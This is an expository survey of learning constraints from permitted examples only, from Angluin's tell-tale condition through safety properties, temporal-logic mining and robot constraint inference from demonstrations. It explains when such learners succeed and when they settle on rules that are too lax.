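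The class "at most c" passes, but it is in one sense as hard as a learnable class can be. Jain and colleagues proved that a learner for these limits, with c between 0 and 1, can be converted into a learner for any other learnable class. The conversion runs an ordinary learner for the other class on the original examples and generates a sequence of numbers from its guesses. Whenever that learner changes its guess, the numbers rise by an amount that encodes the new guess. There are always more fractions between any two, so there is room for any number of later changes. The learner for limits receives these numbers as its examples, and the conversion translates its guessed limits back into guesses about the other class.

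The same property means that the number of wrong guesses has no upper bound. For a whole-number limit of 50, the highest-speed learner changes its guess at most 50 times. If fractions are allowed, the driver may do 49, then 49.5, then 49.75 and so on for any number of steps before reaching 50, and the learner changes its guess at every step.

### Boxes, polytopes and half-spaces

A constraint may limit several measurements at once. Suppose a reactor has to stay between 60 and 80 °C and between 1 and 5 bar, inclusive. Its permitted set is a *closed box*. The opposite corners (60 °C, 1 bar) and (80 °C, 5 bar) are a tell-tale, because any box that contains both contains the whole permitted box. Four states, one on each side of the box, also form a tell-tale, so the reactor does not have to reach two extremes at the same time.

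The learner can guess the smallest closed box that contains all the examples. This guess always lies inside the true box, so it is safe to act on even before it is correct.

A *polytope* is a more general region, with flat faces and no dents. For example, if the temperature in degrees plus ten times the pressure in bar must also be at most 120, the box loses its corner at (80, 5) and becomes a polytope with five corners: (60, 1), (80, 1), (80, 4), (70, 5) and (60, 5).

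The class of closed, bounded polytopes has tell-tales, because the corners of each polytope form one. Any convex region that contains all the corners contains the whole polytope. Every tell-tale in this class must also include every corner. If a finite set of permitted states omits a corner, a straight cut can remove that corner without removing any state in the set, and the remaining polytope is a stricter candidate that permits the whole set.

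The number of examples needed therefore depends on what the engineer knows about the shape. With ten measurements, a box has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. Two opposite corners are enough if the engineer knows that the permitted set is a box, but the learner has to see all 1,024 if it could be any polytope.

*Geometrical Concept Learning and Convex Polytopes* (Hegedüs, 1994) gives efficient methods for a related task, in which the points lie on a finite grid and the learner constructs the smallest convex region containing the target. The approach is practical when the target is an intersection of half-spaces, because such a region has few corners. The learner can also ask questions, such as whether a proposed region covers the whole target. The answers give it information about violations that a learner shown only permitted behaviour does not receive.

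A *half-space* is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a drone must stay on one side of a straight border but may fly directly above the border itself. Its permitted set is a closed half-space, or in two dimensions a half-plane. If every straight border is possible, the class passes, because any single point on the border is a tell-tale. One half-plane can lie inside another only if their borders are parallel, since if the borders cross, each half-plane contains points outside the other. A stricter candidate therefore has a parallel border further back, so it forbids every point on the original border.

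One border point is enough for the theorem, although infinitely many borders at other angles pass through the same point. The learner rules these out as the drone visits places they forbid. Until then, the learner may guess a border at the wrong angle and so permit some places beyond the true one.

The class of half-planes no longer meets the tell-tale condition if "no constraint" is added to it. Any finite set of positions fits on one side of some border, so no finite set can rule out a border. Adding all the bounded polygons to the half-planes also breaks the condition, although each class meets it separately. Any finite set of points in a half-plane fits inside a bounded polygon within that half-plane, so the half-plane no longer has a tell-tale.

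### An obstacle in a corridor

A robot works in a corridor 10 metres long, which may contain one obstacle. The robot's position is a fraction between 0 and 10. An obstacle from a to b forbids every position strictly between a and b, but the robot may touch either edge. The candidates are "the corridor is empty" and one rule for each possible obstacle.

If an obstacle can be arbitrarily short, the class can't be learned from permitted examples alone, because the empty corridor has no tell-tale. Any finite set of positions leaves gaps where an obstacle could fit. Even if the robot has stopped at every whole centimetre, an obstacle 5 millimetres long could lie between two of the stops.

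The rules with an obstacle do have tell-tales, namely the obstacle's two edges. A stricter rule's obstacle would cover the original one and extend beyond at least one edge, so the stricter rule would forbid that edge.

Now suppose every possible obstacle is at least 1 metre long. The 21 positions 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 10 then form a tell-tale for the empty corridor, because any such obstacle covers at least one of them. The edges of each possible obstacle still form its tell-tale, so every constraint in the class has one.

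Fewer positions would be enough. Ten stops between the two ends, spaced 10/11 of a metre (about 91 centimetres) apart, leave no gap long enough for an obstacle. Nine stops are not enough, because they divide the corridor into ten stretches, at least one of which is a metre long or more. The number needed grows as the minimum obstacle length shrinks, and is 1,000 for a minimum of 1 centimetre.

The learner can measure the gaps between neighbouring positions in the record, counting the two ends of the corridor as visited because no candidate forbids them. It guesses that the corridor is empty if no gap is 1 metre or longer, and otherwise that the longest gap is the obstacle. The robot eventually visits both edges of a real obstacle, and all the other gaps shrink below a metre, so the guess becomes correct and stays correct.

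A second robot can use the record safely long before then. It may cross any gap shorter than 1 metre, because the obstacle would not fit there, and it should stay out of longer gaps. Unlike in the example of the forbidden bays, a finite record here shows that some unvisited positions are permitted. This safety depends on the assumed minimum length being right. If the engineer assumes 1 metre but the corridor contains a 30-centimetre obstacle, the learner will eventually guess that the corridor is empty.

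If the edges are forbidden too, the class fails even with the minimum length, for the same reason as "less than c". Any finite set of permitted positions leaves a gap beside the obstacle, and extending the obstacle slightly into that gap gives a stricter rule that fits the same positions.

The example also shows that Wright's theorem about unions does not extend to all learnable classes. With one obstacle, the permitted set is the union of the two closed intervals on either side of it. Closed intervals have tell-tales because they are one-dimensional boxes, but unions of two closed intervals do not, because the gap between them can be arbitrarily short. The theorem does not apply because closed intervals lack finite elasticity. Even inside the corridor, the interval from 0 to c can be extended endlessly by smaller and smaller amounts.

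### Where the failures come from

The classes that fail do so because they contain a rule that can be tightened either arbitrarily far away or by an arbitrarily small amount. For "no limit", "nothing is forbidden" and "no border", a stricter rule may forbid only states beyond everything in the record. For "less than c" and the corridor with short obstacles, it may forbid only a tiny region between the recorded states.

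A constraint can have a tell-tale even if it can be tightened by arbitrarily small amounts. "At most 50" has one because every stricter limit forbids the speed 50, so that single example excludes them all. A candidate lacks a tell-tale only if no finite set of examples excludes every stricter rule. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, make this idea precise by proving that Angluin's condition is equivalent to a separation property of a suitable topological space.

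An engineer can prevent both kinds of failure by bounding the region and setting a minimum size for the changes. Suppose all states lie in a bounded region, and every rule stricter than P forbids a ball of at least some fixed radius that lies entirely inside P. A fine enough grid has a point in every such ball, so the grid points that P permits are a tell-tale. The 21 positions in the corridor are an example. In a room 10 metres square, a grid with half-metre spacing has 21² = 441 points, and any circular obstacle at least 1 metre across covers at least one of them. A 10-metre cube with the same spacing has 9,261 points.

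### Finite state spaces

If there are only finitely many states, every class has tell-tales, because each permitted set is finite and is its own tell-tale. This guarantee can be worthless in practice. Computers store measurements with limited precision, so even "less than 50" has a tell-tale when speeds are stored this way. In the standard 64-bit format, the largest number below 50 is only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ below it, and the driver would have to drive at exactly that speed to provide the tell-tale.

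For finite domains, the useful question is how large the tell-tales are. Suppose a robot moves on a 10 × 10 grid and all 100 cells are permitted. The class of constraints determines how many cells the learner must see before it can safely conclude that all of them are permitted.

| Candidate rules | Smallest tell-tale of "every cell is permitted" |
|---|---|
| the permitted cells form a rectangle | 2 cells, at opposite corners |
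| at most one block of 3 × 3 cells is forbidden | 9 cells, where rows 3, 6 and 9 cross columns 3, 6 and 9 |
| at most one row is forbidden | 10 cells, one in each row |
| at most one cell is forbidden | all 100 cells |
| any set of cells may be permitted | all 100 cells |

When at most one cell can be forbidden, "nothing is forbidden" has a tell-tale only if the number of cells is finite, and that tell-tale must contain every cell.

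When every set of cells is a candidate, the only tell-tale of a permitted set with at least two cells is the whole set. If the examples leave out a permitted cell, a stricter rule that also forbids that cell fits them too. The learner can therefore never conclude that an unvisited cell is permitted, so it does not generalise. The same difficulty can arise with far fewer candidates than the grid's 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of cells. A class with only 101 candidates, "nothing is forbidden" and "only this cell is forbidden" for each cell, needs just as many examples to show that everything is permitted.

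### Tell-tales on the boundary

In many of the classes that have tell-tales, every tell-tale contains states on the boundary of the permitted set. A tell-tale for the speed limit "at most 50" must contain 50, because otherwise a stricter limit, set at the highest speed in the tell-tale, would still permit every speed in it. For the same reason, a tell-tale for a half-plane must contain a point on the border, and a tell-tale for a polytope must contain all its corners.

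Careful people and machines tend to avoid these states. The learner may then settle on a stricter rule, as it does with the driver who never goes above 45 under a limit of 50. In the corridor, if the robot keeps 20 centimetres away from the obstacle on both sides, the obstacle will seem 40 centimetres longer than it is.

An engineer who knows the exact margin can correct for it. If every driver's highest speed is exactly 5 km/h below the limit, the limit is the highest observed speed plus 5. If the engineer knows only that the margin is between 0 and 5, and the drivers' highest speed is 45, the limit could be anything from 45 to 50. Adding 5 could then make the guess too lax, and no permitted example would correct it.

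For limits, boxes and polytopes, any set of examples that fits some candidate has a strictest fitting candidate, which lies inside all the others that fit. If a learner always guesses this candidate, missing boundary examples make its guess too strict, but the guess never includes a state outside the true permitted set.

Forbidden lists and half-planes have no such strictest candidate, so missing examples can leave a dangerous error in place forever. Kleinberg and Wei give an example in which the only forbidden number is odd and the learner sees only even numbers. In the warehouse, suppose bay 7 is forbidden and the robot never has a reason to enter an odd-numbered bay. A learner that picks the lowest unvisited bay will guess forever that only bay 1 is forbidden, and so will permit bay 7. Other learners do no better, because nothing in the record distinguishes bay 7 from the other odd-numbered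 bays.

A drone that stays well away from the border can cause the same problem. If it flies only over a small area, many borders at different angles fit all its positions, and the learner may choose one that permits places beyond the true border. In such classes, a demonstrator's caution can make the learned rule less safe.

### The verdicts together

The entries for failing classes name the candidates that lack a tell-tale.

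| Class of constraints | Verdict | Tell-tale |
|---|---|---|
| **Infinitely many numbered states** | | |
| exactly k forbidden | passes | any one permitted state |
| at most k forbidden (k ≥ 1) | fails | none for "nothing is forbidden" |
| any finite number forbidden | fails | none for any candidate |
| forbidden states all on a known finite list of suspects | passes | the permitted suspects, or any permitted state if there are none |
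| **Whole numbers from 0 upwards** | | |
| lower limits, including "no limit" | passes | the limit itself |
| upper limits | passes | the limit itself |
| upper limits and "no limit" | fails | none for "no limit" |
| **Fractions** | | |
| "at most c" | passes | c |
| "less than c" | fails | none for any candidate |
| closed boxes | passes | two opposite corners |
| bounded closed polytopes | passes | all corners |
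| closed half-spaces | passes | one boundary point |
| closed half-spaces and "no constraint" | fails | none for "no constraint" |
| **Corridor with at most one obstacle, edges permitted** | | |
| obstacle of any length | fails | none for the empty corridor |
| obstacle at least 1 metre long | passes | 21 points half a metre apart if empty, otherwise the obstacle's two edges |
| **Finitely many states** | | |
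| any class | passes | at worst, the whole permitted set |

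## Constraints on sequences of actions: which classes have tell-tales

Some rules concern the order of actions, so no list of forbidden states can express them. Suppose a robot has two actions, a (check the area) and b (move one step), and must never move twice without a check in between. Either action is harmless by itself, and only the pair bb breaks the rule. For such rules, each example is a *run*, a finite sequence of actions such as aab, and the permitted set is a set of runs.

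### Safety properties

*Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) starts from a distinction that Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually does. If two programs share a printer, "they never print at the same time" is a safety property, and "a program that asks for the printer eventually gets it" is a liveness property.

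The formal definition applies to infinite runs, so a machine that stops is treated as staying in its last state forever. A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at a definite step, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule.

A finite run is permitted if it can be ended or continued without a violation. Every beginning of a permitted run is also permitted. For example, if aba is permitted, so are ab, a and the empty run, because each can be extended to aba. The permitted finite runs determine the whole safety property, since an endless run complies exactly when all its beginnings are permitted. A learner that has identified these finite runs has therefore identified the constraint even for a machine that never stops.

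A finite run can show that a machine has broken a rule, but it can't show that the machine will keep following a rule it can still break. The run abb violates the robot's rule against bb, whatever actions follow. After a million actions without bb, the next two could still be bb.

This kind of learner cannot learn liveness properties. If the robot must eventually return to its dock, no finite run violates the rule, because the robot could still return later. Every finite run is therefore permitted, just as if there were no rule. Adding a deadline, such as "return within 100 actions", makes the rule a safety property. Alpern and Schneider prove that any rule a finite-state machine reading endless runs can specify splits into a safety property and a liveness property. The learner can learn only the safety part from permitted finite runs.

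### All regular safety properties together

A rule about runs is regular if a machine with finitely many internal states can check it. Each action takes the machine from one state to the next, and the state records whatever still matters about the past. The robot's rule needs three states: "the last action was not a move", "the last action was a move" and "the rule is broken".

The class of all regular safety properties fails the tell-tale test. It contains "at most n moves" for every n, as well as "any number of moves". In any finite set of runs, some run has the most moves, say 40. The rule "at most 40 moves" then permits the whole set but is stricter than "any number of moves", so "any number of moves" has no tell-tale. The class "some limit or none" fails for the same reason, with a limit on speed instead of the number of moves.

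As with the speed limits, Johnson's general version of Gold's theorem covers this class, but Gold's original does not. The original applies only to classes that contain every finite set, and this class excludes finite sets such as {ab} that are not closed under taking beginnings.

Any regular safety property P that permits runs of unlimited length also lacks a tell-tale. The rule "obey P, and stop after n actions" is regular too, and for a large enough n it permits any given finite set of runs from P. The only candidates with tell-tales are therefore the rules that force the machine to stop within some fixed number of actions.

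Every regular rule can be learned from runs labelled as permitted or forbidden. *Learning Algorithms*, by Björklund, Björklund and Martens, describes a method of Gold's that needs only polynomial time and polynomially many examples. To learn from permitted runs alone, the engineer has to restrict the rules to a narrower class.

### Forbidden patterns of a known length

Suppose the learner knows that the rule forbids some of the pairs aa, ab, ba and bb and nothing else. There are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. If the true rule forbids only bb, the run aaba is a tell-tale by itself. It contains aa, ab and ba, so any rule that permits it permits all three pairs and cannot be stricter than the true rule.

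The learner can always guess the strictest rule that fits, which forbids every pair it has not yet seen.

| New run | Pairs seen so far | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| ab | ab | nothing longer than ab |
| aba | ab, ba | checks and moves alternate |
| abaa | ab, ba, aa | never two moves in a row |

The third guess is correct, so the learner has generalized from nine recorded actions to infinitely many runs. None of its guesses permits bb, so a second robot can act on them from the start.

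The same argument works for patterns of any length up to a known k. For each pattern of length at most k that occurs in some permitted run, we choose one such run. The chosen runs form a tell-tale. A candidate that permits all of them can forbid only patterns that never occur in a permitted run, so it permits everything the true rule does.

The corresponding sets in formal language theory are the *k-testable* sets, whose definition also allows special restrictions on how a run begins and ends. *Learning Unions of k-Testable Languages* (2018) gives the standard proof that these sets can be learned from permitted examples. The learner guesses the smallest k-testable set containing the examples so far. This guess can only grow, and it never extends beyond the true set. Since there are finitely many k-testable sets for a given k, the guess eventually stops growing. By then it contains every example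 that will ever appear, so it is the true set.

Tell-tales can be large. With ten actions and patterns of length 3, the record can show that nothing is forbidden only if it contains all 1,000 triples. If a triple were missing, a rule forbidding only that triple would also fit the record and would be stricter than a rule forbidding nothing. A single run of 1,002 actions can contain all the triples. For patterns of length 10, the record would have to contain ten billion patterns.

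Setting k too low is a more serious mistake. Suppose the true rule is "never three moves in a row" and the learner records only pairs. All four pairs occur in permitted runs, so the learned rule forbids nothing.

### Reversible sets

Every finite class has tell-tales, and so do some infinite classes of regular sets. Angluin (1982), in *Inference of reversible languages*, studied one such class for each k = 0, 1, 2, …, the *k-reversible* sets. A regular set is k-reversible if, whenever two runs end in the same k actions and some continuation takes both into the set, every continuation that takes one into the set also takes the other. For k = 0, this applies to any two runs.

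Suppose the robot only moves forwards round a circular track, and starts and ends every shift at its dock. If the track has six stops, complete shifts have 0, 6, 12, … moves, and the set of these shifts is 0-reversible. Each number of stops gives a different set, so the class of 0-reversible sets is infinite.

The shifts with no moves and with six moves are a tell-tale. If a 0-reversible set contains both, they share a continuation, which is to add nothing, so by the definition they share all their continuations. Adding six moves to the empty shift gives a shift in the set, so adding six moves to the six-move shift does too. The set therefore contains the shift of 12 moves, and repeating the argument gives 18, 24 and so on.

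For each k, Angluin gave an algorithm that finds the smallest k-reversible set containing a given finite sample, and she showed that it identifies the class of k-reversible sets from permitted examples. Falucskai notes that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and relies on characteristic sets.

The complete shifts are not a safety property, because a shift of six moves is permitted but its first five moves alone are not. For a set that contains every beginning of its runs, being k-reversible means that any two permitted runs with the same last k actions have the same continuations, so which actions are permitted next depends only on the last k actions. Apart from special rules for the first few actions, such a rule is a list of forbidden patterns of length k + 1, and there are only finitely many such patterns. The k-reversible sets therefore help mainly with rules about how a run must end.

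### When nobody knows the length

If k can be any number, the class of forbidden-pattern rules can't be learned from permitted examples alone, because the rule "nothing is forbidden" has no tell-tale. The class also contains "never n moves in a row" for every n. If the longest stretch of moves in a finite set of runs is seven, for example, the stricter rule "never eight moves in a row" also permits every run in the set, so the set can't be a tell-tale for "nothing is forbidden".

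Each of these rules is k-reversible for some k, so the class of all reversible sets also cannot be learned from permitted examples alone. Angluin's algorithm for an unknown k therefore uses both permitted and forbidden examples.

Removing "no limit" from the class of speed limits made it learnable, but removing "nothing is forbidden" does not help here. Given any rule that permits arbitrarily long runs, and any finite set of runs it permits, we can forbid, as an additional pattern, a permitted run longer than every run in the set. The new rule is stricter but still permits the whole set, so the original rule has no tell-tale either.

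Letting the learner name several candidates at once does not help either. Charikar and colleagues proved that m simultaneous guesses are enough only if the class is a union of m learnable classes, and this class is not such a union.

1. "Nothing is forbidden" belongs to one of the m classes and has a tell-tale there. Forbid one pattern longer than every run in that tell-tale. The new rule permits the tell-tale and is stricter, so it must belong to a different class.
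2. The new rule has a tell-tale in its own class. Forbid a further pattern, longer than every run in both tell-tales. The resulting rule cannot belong to either of the first two classes.
3. Continue in the same way. After m steps, the latest rule belongs to none of the m classes, which is a contradiction.

(The patterns must leave long runs permitted at every step. Long repetitions of ab, then of aab, then of aaab and so on will do.)

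### A known number of states

The engineer can limit the number of states in the checking machine instead of the length of the patterns. This makes the class finite, so it has tell-tales. A machine with n states and m actions has at most nⁿᵐ possible transition tables and 2ⁿ ways to choose which states count as permitted. For three states and two actions, that gives at most 3⁶ × 2³ = 5,832 machines.

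A program can also compute tell-tales. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that if one n-state machine is stricter than another, they differ on some run of at most n² actions. The set of all permitted runs of up to n² actions is therefore a tell-tale. With three states and two possible actions, this set contains at most 1,023 runs, none longer than nine actions. With ten states, the runs have up to 100 actions and there can be more than 10³⁰ of them, although much smaller tell-tales may exist.

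Bounding the number of states removes the problem with counting. To enforce "at most N moves", a machine needs N + 2 states, one for each count from 0 to N and one for "the rule is broken". A ten-state machine can therefore enforce a limit of at most eight moves, so one permitted run with nine moves excludes every such limit. A bound on speed limits worked the same way, when a permitted speed of 131 km/h showed that a road had no limit.

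### Mining rules from permitted runs

Engineers often write rules about runs in *linear temporal logic*, which combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time, including X ("at the next step"), F ("at some point from now on") and G ("always from now on"). The robot's rule becomes G(b → ¬X b), which means that whenever the robot moves, its next action is not a move. The size of a formula is its number of distinct subformulas. The robot's rule has size 5, counting b, X b, ¬X b, b → ¬X b and the whole formula.

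Writing such formulas by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers try to extract them from recorded behaviour. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys the methods. The standard task is to find the smallest formula that correctly classifies a given set of desired and undesired runs. If there are no undesired runs, the smallest formula is *true*, which holds for every run. Choosing the simplest hypothesis usually protects a learner from overfitting, but here it selects the most permissive rule possible.

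Choosing the strictest formula of any size fails in the opposite way, because that formula merely lists the recorded runs. Roy and colleagues combine the two preferences. The user chooses a maximum size n, and the method looks for a formula of at most that size that fits every run, where no other such formula is stricter. They adapted the idea from Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko's 2018 work on machines with a bounded number of states.

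For machines, Roy and colleagues start with the one-state machine that permits everything. They then use a logical constraint solver to look for a machine with at most n states that permits all the recorded runs but is stricter than the current one. If the solver finds such a machine, that machine replaces the current one and the search repeats. Otherwise the search ends. It must end because there are only finitely many machines of that size and the search never finds the same one twice.

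Their methods for formulas also generate artificial negative examples by comparing two formulas and finding a run that satisfies only one of them. These examples steer the search towards stricter formulas but contain no information about real violations.

Roy and colleagues ran three sets of experiments:

- *Random machines.* They generated 1,000 permitted runs from each of 28 random machines with 2 to 10 states. Their method needed on average 0.14 times as many steps as Avellaneda and Petrenko's, but took about as long (1.09 times).
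- *Known formulas.* They took 12 common patterns, such as "this never happens", and generated 10,000 permitted runs of ten steps from each. One of their two methods found a formula at least as strict as the original in five cases, and the other in three.
- *Simulated flights.* From 10,000 records of an uncrewed aircraft, their methods extracted rules such as "it either always glides or never glides" and "a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll".

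The second experiment matters most for safety. In seven of the 12 cases, the better method learned a formula that permits some run that the original forbids, despite having 10,000 examples in each case.

Limits on the search may explain part of this. Both methods had a time limit of 1,000 seconds. Roy and colleagues also capped the runs the better method considered at eight steps, but it would have needed to consider runs of up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps to be certain of finding a strictest formula of size 10.

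The flight data had no true formula to compare with. A regularity in such data could be a rule or merely a habit of the controller.

In Neider and Roy's comparison table, 10 of the 12 entries use both permitted and forbidden runs. The other two use permitted runs alone: the work by Roy and colleagues, and a method by Chou, Ozay and Berenson that relies on cost functions. Neider and Roy explain that most solver-based methods could be adapted to noisy labels by letting the formula misclassify some examples. Missing negative examples are harder to handle because the formula *true* correctly classifies every positive example.

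### What the size bound does

For a fixed set of basic actions, only finitely many formulas have size at most n, so the class is finite. Each permitted set therefore has a tell-tale, as Angluin's theorem requires, including the set described by *true*.

A learner that always guesses a strictest formula that fits the runs seen so far will then succeed in the limit, because the permitted runs eventually rule out every candidate except the true set P and its supersets.

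Before then, a strictest guess can still permit violations. Suppose the bound lets a rule forbid only one pair, and the record contains only the run ab. The rules "no aa", "no ba" and "no bb" all fit, and none is stricter than another. If the true rule is "no bb", a learner that picks "no ba" permits bb until it sees ba.

Choosing n too large or too small carries a risk, but the two risks are unequal. If n is larger than necessary, the class still contains the true rule, but the learner needs more examples. With few examples, its guess may be little more than a list of the recorded runs.

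If n is too small, the class does not contain the true rule. Once the permitted runs have refuted every candidate that lacks part of P, each remaining candidate contains all of P plus at least one violation. The candidate *true* always remains because it permits every run. The learner therefore ends up with a rule that is too lax, no matter how long it observes, even if it always chooses the strictest remaining candidate. The learner that considered only pairs made this error when the true rule forbade three moves in a row.

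### Endless runs

Some systems, such as controllers and servers, are meant to run forever, but a log can contain only the beginning of a run. A beginning can be defined as a positive example if at least one of its endless continuations complies, or only if all of them do. Similarly, it can be defined as a negative example if at least one continuation violates the constraint, or only if all of them do.

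de la Higuera and Janodet (2001), in *Inference of ω-Languages from Prefixes*, showed that the class of all regular rules about endless runs is not identifiable under any of these readings. For regular safety properties, they gave a polynomial algorithm that learns from two kinds of beginning: those that some continuation can keep compliant, and those that every continuation leaves in violation. In other words, its examples are finite runs labelled "permitted so far" and "already broken".

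They also proved that no larger class can be identified from these examples. Suppose we add the rule "the robot checks the area infinitely often" to the class of safety properties. Every finite run can be continued with endless checks, so every beginning is positive. The rule "nothing is forbidden" gives the same labels, so no learner can tell the two rules apart.

The same thing happens with any other regular rule that is not a safety property. Alpern and Schneider describe how to turn the machine for such a rule into one for a safety property with the same permitted beginnings. That safety property is already in the class, so the added rule gives the same labels as the property.

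Without the beginnings labelled "already broken", even the class of safety properties is too large to learn. A robot that has made at most n moves can go on checking forever without moving again, so the permitted beginnings of "at most n moves" are all the finite runs with at most n moves. Because of the chain of limits on moves, no learner can succeed here either, unless the engineer can bound the length of the patterns, the number of states or the size of the formula.

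## Since 2018: learning constraints from demonstrations without recorded violations

Many constraints that robots have to learn belong to classes without tell-tales. If an obstacle can be any size and stand anywhere, for example, no finite record of permitted positions shows that the floor is clear. Roboticists have nevertheless built learners that infer such constraints from safe demonstrations. Each learner relies on an extra assumption in place of the missing violations, and if that assumption is false, the learned constraint may be wrong.

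### A shortcut that nobody took

Suppose a robot moves horizontally or vertically, one cell at a time, on a floor of nine cells. An expert drives it from A2 to C2 through the top row.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | visited | visited | visited |
| **2** | start | not visited | goal |
| **3** | not visited | not visited | not visited |

The demonstration shows that five cells are permitted. Each of the other four may be permitted or forbidden, so 2⁴ = 16 candidate constraints fit the demonstration, including the one that forbids nothing.

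Now suppose the learner also knows that the expert always takes a shortest permitted route. The expert's route took four moves, but the direct route through B2 takes two. Since A2 and C2 are permitted, the expert would have taken the direct route if B2 were permitted too, so B2 must be forbidden. This rules out eight of the 16 candidates, including "nothing is forbidden", although nobody has driven into B2.

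The learner can't infer anything about row 3 from the demonstration, because the route through that row also takes four moves and the expert had no reason to prefer it. If B3 is forbidden too, the learner can find out only from another task, such as driving from A3 to C3.

The same assumption can make an unlearnable class learnable. Suppose the floor extends endlessly in all directions and at most one cell is forbidden. As with the machine commands, "nothing is forbidden" has no tell-tale. But suppose the expert eventually drives between every two permitted cells, always by a shortest permitted route. The learner can guess "nothing is forbidden" until the expert makes a detour between the left and right neighbours of some cell, and from then on guess that this cell is forbidden. If a cell is forbidden, the expert will eventually drive from its left neighbour to its right neighbour and have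 to go around it. If no cell is forbidden, the expert never makes such a detour.

This restricts how the teacher chooses examples, which is one of the remedies Gold proposed. Angluin's theorem still holds, but it now applies to the routes an expert would drive under each rule. "Nothing is forbidden" permits more cells than "only B2 is forbidden", but an expert following the first rule would never drive the detour. Neither set of routes contains the other, so a single route can refute the laxer rule.

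### From cheaper routes to forbidden cells

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm divides the space into G cells and allows any set of cells to be forbidden, which gives 2ᴳ candidates. Its inputs include the cost function that the demonstrator is trying to minimise, a model of how the robot moves, the limits on the robot's controls, and the start and goal of each task. It assumes that the demonstrator obeys every constraint and comes close to the lowest cost possible under those constraints.

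1. For each demonstration, sample trajectories that satisfy all the known constraints and cost less. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere.
2. Give each cell a variable that is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. On a demonstration, every variable must be 0. On a cheaper trajectory, the variables must add up to at least 1.
3. Use an integer-programming solver to find values that meet all these requirements.

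The lower-cost trajectories are generated, like the artificial negatives of Roy and colleagues, but they carry information about real violations because the demonstrator chose not to take them.

A trajectory that scores better than the demonstration usually shows only that at least one of its cells is forbidden. On a grid of 25 cells, such a trajectory through seven cells with permitted ends rules out at most one candidate in 32. If it differs from the demonstration in only one cell, that cell must be forbidden, which rules out half the candidates. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample trajectories that change only a short part of a demonstration.

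They illustrated the effect on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where the robot could also move diagonally and had to keep its path short. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) candidates for the forbidden region.

| Demonstrations | Candidates that fit the demonstrations | Candidates that also explain the unused cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
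| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three candidates differ only in which of two cells they forbid. No task has a better route that passes through just one of these cells, so the learner can't tell whether one or both are forbidden. Both are, so two of the three candidates are too lax. The correct one forbids every cell that no demonstration visited.

A learner that always picked the strictest candidate would have found the right answer from the four demonstrations alone. Inferred violations never rule out the strictest candidate, because they can show that a cell is forbidden but not that an unvisited cell is permitted. They help a learner that would otherwise choose a rule that is too lax. To permit an unvisited cell, the learner still needs a restriction on the class or a preference among the candidates.

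Chou and colleagues used a preference for maps in which neighbouring cells have the same status. In simulations with this preference, the solver recovered a U-shaped region exactly and made almost no errors for a car with limited steering. However, the preference does not guarantee that the cells marked as forbidden are actually forbidden.

To obtain a guarantee, Chou and colleagues test the cells one at a time. They assume a cell is permitted and use the solver to look for a map that still explains all the data. If there is none, the cell must be forbidden. Under suitable conditions on the grid and the thickness of the forbidden region, every cell on the resulting list is truly forbidden. In their experiments, the list covered much less than the true forbidden region. A robot that treated all the other cells as permitted would therefore risk entering forbidden ones, even though Chou and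 colleagues call the estimate conservative.

They also proved a limit on how long the list can become. The learner can conclude that a particular state on a cheaper trajectory is forbidden only if it knows that all the others are permitted. That state is therefore at most one time step away from a permitted state, so only an outer shell of the forbidden region can be listed. Even parts of the shell may stay off the list. For instance, if cost is path length, no shorter route passes through just one forbidden state along a long straight edge of the region.

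A learner may need fewer demonstrations if the constraint depends on a measurable feature instead of a place. In one experiment, a robot had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner divided the possible slopes, from 0 to 0.15, into steps of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from a single path across hilly terrain.

### When the demonstrator had another reason

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, the October 2026 paper with the quadcopter, still assumes that the expert's demonstrations are optimal, which requires the learner to know everything that matters to the expert. Suppose B2 is actually permitted, and the expert took the top row because a colleague had asked the expert to look at its shelves. The learner's cost function counts only moves, so the learner wrongly concludes that B2 is forbidden.

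This error is on the safe side, and a later drive through B2 would correct it. When a demonstration shows that a supposedly forbidden cell is permitted, Chou and colleagues discard the inferred violation that caused the conflict.

A false violation can also make the learned rule too lax, by leading the learner to forbid the wrong cell. Suppose only cell Y is forbidden. The expert avoids a shorter route through X and Y, and the learner correctly concludes that at least one of them is forbidden. For a private reason, the expert also avoids a shorter route through X and Z, and the learner concludes that at least one of those two is forbidden. A learner that forbids as few cells as possible will now forbid only X, which explains both detours, and permit Y. The error remains until the expert drives through X or another detour gives evidence that Y is forbidden.

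Demonstrators may also not be perfectly efficient. If their cost is at most a factor of 1 + δ above the optimum, and a demonstration has cost c, only trajectories that cost less than c/(1 + δ) are certain to be violations. On the nine-cell floor, the two-move shortcut is still certain to be a violation if the expert's routes are always less than twice as long as necessary. If they can be twice as long or longer, the learner can conclude nothing from the detour.

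Chou and colleagues tested a softer version with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. Trajectories with a cost below 90% of the human's counted as certain violations. As the cost rose from 90% to 100%, the assumed probability of a violation fell steadily from 1 to 0. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments. They had expected this because some of the inferred labels may be wrong.

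### Unknown aims and a convex permitted set

If the learner doesn't know what a demonstrator wants, it can't tell which other routes the demonstrator would have preferred, so it can't conclude that an unused shortcut is forbidden. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. The learner guesses that the permitted set is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

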